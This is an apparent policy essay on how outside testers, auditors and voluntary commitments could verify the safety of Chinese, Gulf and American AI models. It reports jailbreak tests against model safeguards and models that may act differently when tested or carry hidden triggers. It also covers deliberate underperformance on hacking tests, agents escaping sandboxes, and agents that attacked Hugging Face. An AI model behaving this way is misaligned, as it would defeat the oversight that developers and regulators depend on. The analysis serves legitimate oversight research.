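Models could also refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, whoever gives the order. On the appeals court's reading, though, an agency might treat such a refusal as a supply-chain risk if the developer built it in on its own initiative. A legislature could settle this by passing a law that requires the refusal, so that it was no longer the developer's choice.

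Most of these safeguards need a court or legislature that can say no to the executive. In China, separating the testers from the armed forces might slow a misuse the leaders wanted, but would probably not prevent it.

### Leaving the power with the company

Weak government oversight, however, leaves decisions about dangerous models to unelected executives. Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters, and they want governments to increase oversight of developers while accepting limits on their own use of AI.

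The Anthropic dispute supports the reply in one respect. The two limits on military use existed because Anthropic chose them, and it could have dropped them as it dropped the others. A law passed by the legislature would protect citizens from mass surveillance better than a company's limits, because a supplier can't overrule it and an agency can't avoid it by changing suppliers. Where courts still work, a strong overseer with divided powers is therefore safer than a weak one.

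The reply is much weaker in China, where the state controls developers whether or not it oversees them for safety. With a weak safety regulator, the leadership would have just as much power over companies but know less about accidents. Foreigners who want to help Chinese regulators can reduce the danger of misuse by choosing what they teach. Methods for containing an AI agent or responding to an incident are of little use to an attacker, whereas a test that shows a model how to break into a power grid is nearly a weapon itself.

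## Testing released models without permission

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, and neither its developer nor the developer's government can stop them. Testers don't have to visit the company, ask it for an account or show it their questions. If a Chinese company published the imagined grid-breaking model, an institute in London could find out what it does even if all its engineers were afraid to speak.

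Closed models give testers much weaker access. When someone tests one through the developer's website or paid service, the developer can record the questions, add filters, swap in another version or close the account.

### How an evaluation works

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. Z.ai had published the weights on 16 June 2026.

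CAISI then had to make sure it was running the right version of the model correctly. A model can exist in more than one numerical format, and a compressed format needs less memory but may perform worse. CAISI chose the compressed format that Z.ai seemed to use for customers and applied Z.ai's recommended settings. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results, so a faulty installation was unlikely to explain low scores on other tests.

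CAISI then ran capability tests. In ExploitBench, a benchmark built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. The benchmark has 41 flaws, and a model earns credit for up to 16 signs of progress on each. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available credit, compared with 41 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters switched off, because a filter that blocks an attack also hides what the model can do.

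Testers use these reference models to interpret scores and to check developers' claims. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public set of programming problems, it scored 75 per cent, 12 points behind Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored 42 per cent, 19 points behind. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or not, so the private result is probably the better guide, although nobody outside CAISI can check it.

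To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and fits them to the results so that

log-odds of solving the task = ability − difficulty

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves it half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91 per cent of the time. GLM-5.2 was about as capable on this scale as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

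Finally, CAISI tested the safeguards. It made 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, first plainly and then with publicly known jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to build a working attack but was given no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

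CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. Anyone with the weights can make such a copy, so the safeguard results show the minimum help an attacker could get from the model.

### What the institutes found

CAISI had already assessed several models from DeepSeek and from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Later that month, AISI and CAISI released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

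| Models | Tester and date | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests; American models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | 40% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark; GPT-5 scored 73.5% | None reported |
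| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks | Rarely obstructed the tests |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Step 17 of a 32-step attack on average; best American models reached 28.5 | Did not prevent attempted attacks |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, which ranged from tasks a data analyst might manage to tasks that need ten years' experience. It also ran models ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models through most of 2025, and found that it had since narrowed.

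How far a model trails the frontier depends on what the testers measure. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. On AISI's short tasks, it matched a model released five months earlier, but on the simulated network it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been among the leaders.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The true rate could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. If it is 10 per cent and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, so a well-run power company would be much harder to attack. The two institutes still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks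 on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

That result supports part of the argument in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Remler wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. He writes as an advocate, for a programme that aims to "secure America's edge" in technology, and some of his evidence is weaker than it sounds. He says that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, but CAISI measured that in 2025 on a single DeepSeek model, R1-0528. A month after Remler's paper appeared, CAISI reported that publicly known attacks of this kind had never succeeded against GLM-5.2.

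Remler also says that the most serious risks come more from China's political system than from the models. He may be right, but benchmarks cannot settle the question, because they measure what a model can do and not how a government intends to use it.

### A rival government as judge

CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which restricts chip sales to some of the companies CAISI tests. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they clearly showed that "American AI dominates". A Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that CAISI would publish a result in the developer's favour.

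CAISI has published some findings favorable to Chinese models. It reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, ahead of the American ones, and that it resisted hijacking better than other open models. Britain's AISI, using its own tasks, also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Britain is an American ally, so agreement between the two institutes would not persuade everyone in Beijing. But because the weights are public, Chinese scientists can repeat any test that uses a public benchmark and publish their own results if they differ.

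Invented scores are therefore a smaller worry than slanted choices about what to compare and emphasise. In 2025 CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, citing one American model that did similar work for 35 per cent less. But in AISI's 2026 comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models solved every time. The two institutes tested different models at different times, so both findings may be correct. Small differences in scores also deserve caution, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in the joint one.

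Evaluators inside China can help with the problem of trust, because Beijing cannot easily dismiss their warnings as American propaganda. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the group's newsletter, AI Safety in China. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings depend heavily on how Concordia calculates its indices, however, and a group with an office in Beijing has to consider how officials will react to what it publishes. Concordia still discusses its findings openly, whereas the state institute CAICT has kept most of its results anonymous.

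### What outside tests miss

Outside tests miss anything a developer keeps to itself, including stronger models that it uses internally and special versions for the armed forces.

Published weights also reveal little about how the developer made the model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese developers of open-weight models normally keep their training data and code private. One current dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Anthropic says that Zhipu (Z.ai), Moonshot and others did this without permission, while Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's improvements came from design changes, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Anthropic says it detected and disrupted these attempts, which suggests its evidence came from monitoring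 its own service and not from examining the Chinese models.

Testing a released model also doesn't show outsiders how well its developer protects unreleased models from theft. Nobody needs to steal weights that are already public, but the developer's next model may be stored on a badly protected server.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Testers with the weights have an advantage because they can study the model's inner workings and disguise their questions in as many ways as they like without the developer watching. They still can't rule out a hidden trigger that they never try. Ordinary conditions, such as the language of the questions, can also change the results a great deal. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so a tester who used only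 English would have missed most of the effect.

AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance. Its study covers only cyber tasks, so it cannot show whether the same models could help someone make a pathogen.

### Findings that arrive too late

After a bad test result, the developer cannot recall published weights, repair the safeguards in other people's copies, or see who is using them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, therefore proposes releasing models in stages and opening them fully only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

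NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the weights came out (NIST, 2026). Remler complains that by June 2026 the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months after release and after CAISI had finished the technical work. He wants results within 72 hours. That would help people decide whether to install a model, but many people could download it within those three days.

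The institutes were faster with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it as an online service on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The joint assessment appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline, but the institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot published the weights anyway. It may have found the report reassuring, since the institutes had found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how a small private auditor had tested a copy on someone else's servers by 10 August.

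A late finding can still help companies decide which weaknesses to repair first, and it can make a developer more careful with its next model. But hackers can use a model before the institutes have tested it. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

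### Whether Chinese developers are holding models back

Some Chinese developers have begun to restrict their models or review security before release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but only after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

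The Chinese government is also pushing to restrict access to models. In July, officials considered limits on foreign access that went as far as barring public release, and the Commerce Ministry discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to CNAS (2026). On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold. No Chinese company has released a model trained with more than about a fifth of the computing threshold.

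The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft curbs exempt technology already in the public domain and promise streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed an interim registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). It is not yet clear whether automatic licences will be a formality or a real check.

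The outright bans matter more for outside testing. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists among the proposed bans AI that is very good at carrying out cyberattacks, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. If China enforces these bans, fewer attackers abroad will get such models, which is a gain for safety, but foreign institutes will lose the chance to examine the models they have most reason to worry about. They could still test whatever Chinese companies offer as an online service, which the draft does not restrict, but they would have less access to the models that way.

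Weak Chinese releases will also become harder to interpret. VOA reports that Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, and one source blamed new American limits on renting computing power abroad. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has fallen behind, withheld its best model, or removed the model's most dangerous skills before publishing it. Nobody abroad can check whether Tencent still has a version of Hy4 with its cyber abilities intact.

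### How much testing raises the chance of detection

How far outside testing raises *p*, the probability of detection in the commitment condition, depends on whether the model comes out. Let *r* be the chance that the developer publishes the weights, *d* the chance that testers then expose the waiver, and *s* the chance that foreigners learn of it some other way if the weights stay private. Then

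p = r × d + (1 − r) × s

Suppose *d* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.1. If the developer always publishes, *p* is 0.9, and the weak-court government in the earlier example keeps its rule. If the developer publishes only half the time, *p* falls to 0.5, the expected penalty drops from 11 to 7, and the government again does better by waiving the rule. With these numbers, it keeps the rule only if *r* is above 0.875.

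The government can also influence *r*. If it waives a rule so that its armed forces can use the grid-breaking model, it will make sure the weights stay private, and *p* will be close to *s*. Testing is much better at exposing a government that lets a company publish a dangerous model, although by then the model is already in circulation. Fear of exposure could still prevent such a release if the government expects a serious penalty.

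At present, a test often cannot show that a developer has broken a rule, because no relevant rule exists. China's approval standard sets no limit on a model's ability to attack computer systems, so Moonshot did not need a waiver to publish Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

Heavier penalties could make detection harder. If foreign governments punished developers for what testers found in published weights, a company that expected a bad result could stop publishing its weights. Chinese developers have strong reasons to continue, because open weights have won them users around the world, so a modest penalty might not deter them. A severe penalty could leave foreign testers with only the models that developers were confident would pass.

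## Third-party audits and voluntary commitments

Outside testers can examine only what a developer releases, so they would probably miss a secret waiver that let the armed forces use the grid-breaking model. A third-party audit could make detection more likely by giving an independent body access to unreleased models. The developer may grant this access voluntarily or because a law requires it. Either way, foreigners benefit only if the auditor sees enough to find the waiver and can tell someone abroad.

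### What an auditor can see

The lowest level of access is an account on the developer's service. An auditor with this access can show that a model is able to plan an attack on a power grid, but can't rule this out, because a filter may be hiding the ability. The developer can also read the auditor's questions, though cryptography can help keep them private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an evaluation in which Google could not see the tester's prompts.

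At the next level, the auditor gets the model's weights, as testers of open-weight models do, and its training records. The records may explain how the model came to behave as it does. For example, if a developer had trained the model to do badly on hacking tests, testing the finished model might not reveal this, but the training data and the copies saved during training could.

The highest level of access adds the developer's staff and premises. Engineers can tell the auditor about test results that managers ignored, and internal messages show what people believed at the time. An auditor who works in the building and talks to engineers has a reasonable chance of learning that a secret model exists, while one who sees only what the developer hands over might never find out.

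AVERI, an American auditing institute founded in January 2026 by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, has turned these differences into four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Auditing the grid-breaking model would require something close to the top level.

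Even with full access, auditors could find dangers more convincingly than they could rule them out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test setting.

### Who chooses, pays and protects the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and if it also pays the auditor, it can hire a different one after a bad report. An auditor who finds a serious problem may also need protection from lawsuits and, in some countries, from arrest.

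*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where accidents could hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain and the information was sensitive, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals, and estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. It describes how countries organise audits but does not measure how well the audits work. It also rates public bodies as the most independent auditors because the public can scrutinise them, but that scrutiny is missing in China and the Gulf.

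The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor that the plant hired and paid. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

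Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the system was largely corrupt anyway. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the readings.

The economists and the state's pollution regulator then ran an experiment with all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed the rules for them for two years:

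- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

At the plants that kept the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent met the legal limit for dust in boiler smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest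 firms. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Some cheating continued. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39 per cent of dust readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 per cent in that range.

Part of this design would work even better for AI than for air pollution, because a second team can repeat a test on an identical saved copy of a model, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. But Gujarat also had a regulator that wanted accurate readings and acted on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Better incentives led private auditors to report accurately to this regulator. The same incentives would be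 much less useful if the regulator did not want accurate reports, or if the people who needed them lived abroad.

### Why a bounty for auditors can fail

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to show how paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can backfire, even though it rewards only those who find something. In this kind of model, players gradually copy whichever strategy is earning more. Auditors decide whether to be diligent or lax, and AI companies see their choice before deciding whether to take safety precautions. In the main example, being diligent costs an auditor 1 unit and gives it a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, while lax auditors catch none. The government can't tell diligent auditors from lax ones in advance and has 1.2 units to spend for each company audited.

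Bova compares the bounty with what he calls a "vigilant" incentive. Under this scheme, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. With the example's numbers, the model gives these net payoffs:

| How companies behave | Bounty: diligent auditor | Bounty: lax auditor | Vigilant: diligent auditor | Vigilant: lax auditor |
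|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only when the auditor is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row matters most. A company facing a diligent auditor behaves well, so the auditor catches nothing, collects no bounty and can't recover its costs. Auditors learn to be lax, and companies go back to behaving unsafely. The vigilant scheme makes diligence profitable by rewarding the auditor for deterring bad behaviour. But if companies are always unsafe, diligent auditors still lose money at this level of payment, which slows the move to safer behaviour. Lax auditors also earn more when companies are always safe, so standards can slip again.

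Bova's results come from a simulation with 50 auditors and 50 companies, and the benefit weakened when about ten companies dominated the market, which is about how concentrated frontier AI is. The scheme also needs a government that notices when an auditor has missed something and is willing to admit it. A government that had asked a developer for the dangerous model could use the same power to take money from an auditor who reported it.

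### Embedded evaluators in American companies

American AI auditing in 2026 resembles Gujarat's old rules more than its new ones, because the developer chooses the auditor and sets most of the terms. But auditors are getting deeper access. In September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access".

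On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Among other things, they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* notes that it was still unclear who would fund these evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

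The first arrangements answer these questions differently.

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator does | Terms or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Assesses risks and safety practices | Employee-level access for six researchers |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Anthropic pays; the companies also run a joint business group |
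| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Checks whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can talk to |
| OpenAI and METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Reviews the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
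| OpenAI and Goodfire | Studies models' inner workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are small groups that specialise in testing AI, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. They can see far more than an outside tester. Their access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

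Critics object that this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an engineer with bad news might reasonably keep quiet. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

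A similar argument concerns publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputes this as a general description, saying that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, while it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

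Under a useful compromise in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group calls its right to explain such limits essential. Readers can then at least learn that the developer withheld something. A Chinese auditor would probably find it difficult to publish even that.

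Employees of AI developers are poorly protected too. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

Evaluators also have limited resources. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement the team considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*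 makes a similar complaint about METR's six researchers at Anthropic, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Money can solve the staffing problem but may create conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators want embedded auditors to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Their concern is well founded, since the companies running pollution monitors in China became less reliable after winning other contracts from the cities they monitored.

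State law has only begun to fill the gap. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to hire any. According to the AI policy writer Leicht, California this autumn also joined a few states that have adopted "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check developers under a state's supervision. He wants the federal government to put third-party evaluators inside every leading developer, partly because he thinks embedding officials would be too intrusive. Using third parties would also reduce the danger that officials use access granted for safety for other purposes. Leicht admits that evaluators may grow too close to their hosts, but expects a government mandate to make them more willing to confront a developer. A mandate would have that effect only where the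 developer can't get it quietly withdrawn.

### Labour auditors leave Xinjiang

American evaluators negotiate with companies, but auditors of factories in Xinjiang, in north-west China, had to deal with a state that wanted a particular answer. Clothing brands had long hired firms to check their suppliers for forced labour. As evidence grew that the government was detaining Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, and forcing them to work in factories, the brands needed reliable audits there more than ever.

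In July 2020 the American government warned companies that audits in Xinjiang might not be credible. It cited reports that auditors had been detained, threatened and harassed, and that some had to use government interpreters. Workers could not speak freely either, because complaining about forced labour meant criticising state policy. That September five auditing organisations, including Bureau Veritas of France and TÜV SÜD of Germany, said they would stop labour audits in the region.

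When the auditors withdrew from Xinjiang, buyers lost a source of information that had become misleading. An audit that finds no problems because people are afraid to speak looks like an audit of a good factory, and a brand can use it to reassure customers. After the auditors left, buyers at least knew that a clean report from Xinjiang would be very weak evidence of good conditions.

In December 2023 Volkswagen published an audit of its joint-venture plant in Xinjiang that found no sign of forced labour. A German consultancy oversaw the audit, but lawyers from a Chinese firm conducted the interviews. Staff at the consultancy publicly distanced themselves from the project. Employees at the plant had no safe way to report forced labour, so the audit couldn't establish whether the plant was free of it.

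Auditors still check wages and fire exits in Chinese factories outside Xinjiang, where the state has much less to gain from a false report. The same division would probably apply to AI. An auditor in Hangzhou could report that a chatbot leaked customers' data, and might help a developer stop its agents from escaping a sandbox. If the auditor found that the army was using the model that can disable power grids, the engineers would have as much reason to stay silent as the workers in Xinjiang.

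### Nuclear operators review each other

Audits have also worked across political blocs. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear plant operators realised that an accident in one country could turn the public against reactors everywhere. In May 1989, before the Cold War had ended, operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

The main tool of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the peer review. A team of experienced staff from other operators spends about two weeks at a power station, watching people work, inspecting equipment and interviewing staff. The team compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and gives the operator a confidential report. WANO can't fine anyone or close a reactor. Operators in China and the United Arab Emirates belong to it, and a WANO team reviewed the Emirates' first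 reactor, at Barakah, shortly before it started up in 2020.

Several conditions made this easier than an AI audit would be. No government wants its own reactor to melt down, and the visitors could examine a civilian power station without seeing a weapons programme. Power companies in different countries rarely compete for customers, so an engineer from France could learn how a Chinese plant trains its operators without taking business from it. But an engineer from OpenAI who saw DeepSeek's training methods would learn trade secrets, and both governments would probably object.

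Confidentiality encourages operators to be frank, but it keeps the public from knowing whether a station has fixed its problems. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a WANO member when a tsunami caused three meltdowns there in 2011. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and widened them to cover more of a plant's design and emergency planning.

In the commitment condition, confidential reviews do little to raise *p*, the probability that outsiders detect a waiver, but they reduce accidents that the host government also wants to avoid. Chinese and American developers could use similar reviews for agents that escape their test environments, since neither government gains from a system its developer can't control. Reviewers could discuss containment methods without seeing each other's model weights, though even this might reveal how capable the agents were.

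### Who could audit a Chinese or Gulf developer

Much of the technical work could begin in China now. Concordia AI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already test models, and the Cyberspace Administration could copy most of the Gujarat design. It could assign one of these institutes to each developer at random, pay the institute from a central fund and have another institute repeat some of the tests. This would be cheap because there are so few frontier developers. The institutes would need access to models before release, and the Shanghai laboratory's rivals might not want it to see their weights. The leadership would be better informed, which would help if the danger is an accident or a manager hiding bad news.

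Foreigners would gain much less. Chinese auditors speak the language and may have the security clearance, but they answer to the same authorities as the developer. In the earlier weak-court example, the government follows its own rule only if outsiders have more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a waiver. Suppose an auditor would find a secret model nine times out of ten but could report only one in ten of those findings abroad. Foreigners would then hear about the model from the auditor only 9 per cent of the time.

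Auditors from a neutral country such as Singapore or Switzerland could publish their findings more safely once they were home. Beijing might also trust them not to pass trade secrets to Washington, but only if it were sure they did not depend on American clients or funding. The work inside China would be hardest. Training records could count as data related to national security under the anti-espionage law, and any Chinese staff the auditors hired would still be in China after the report came out. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. Foreign inspectors have gained access to the records of Chinese accounting firms, but only after years of dispute, as the next section describes.

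Secure computation could avoid some of these difficulties. A neutral auditor could test a model on secret questions without seeing its weights, and only the score would leave the country. This would help only with models that the developer submits, and the auditor would still need proof that the model being tested was the one in use.

Foreign auditors look more feasible in the Gulf. The Emirates has relied on foreign expertise for nuclear power, and the first head of its nuclear regulator was a former senior official of the American regulator. Emirati AI developers also depend on American chips, which gives foreigners some bargaining power. But G42's chairman is the national security adviser, so an auditor who found that the security services were misusing a model would be reporting on the services' chief. An auditor chosen and paid from abroad would be safer from pressure, though the Emirates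 could still refuse them a visa.

### What developers have promised

Companies can also promise to manage risks before anyone audits them. The most widely adopted promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and a few others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework that defines the level of risk it considers intolerable and explains how it would keep its models below that level. It also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

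Companies outside America also signed the pledge, including Zhipu (Z.ai) from China and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers in 2025, found that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the pledge.

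The table compares the main developers. The last column gives their overall grades in the December 2025 AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies from A to F.

| Developer | Seoul pledge | Own safety framework at the end of 2025 | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | C+ |
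| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | C |
| Meta | Signed | Published | D range |
| xAI | Signed | Published; final version late | D range |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed | None | D range |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None | D range |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | None | D range |
| G42 | Signed | Published | Not graded |

G42's framework shows that a company in an authoritarian-leaning country can meet the deadline when it wants foreign partners to trust it, but not that anyone could stop G42 from ignoring the framework later.

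In December 2024, according to AI Frontiers, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones. An industry alliance linked to CAICT organised the pledge. The China AI Safety and Development Association presented a slightly stronger version at the World AI Conference in July 2025, but DeepSeek was among the earlier signatories that did not sign it. Its absence doesn't prove that it cares less about safety, since a company may have many reasons for not signing, but nobody required DeepSeek to explain.

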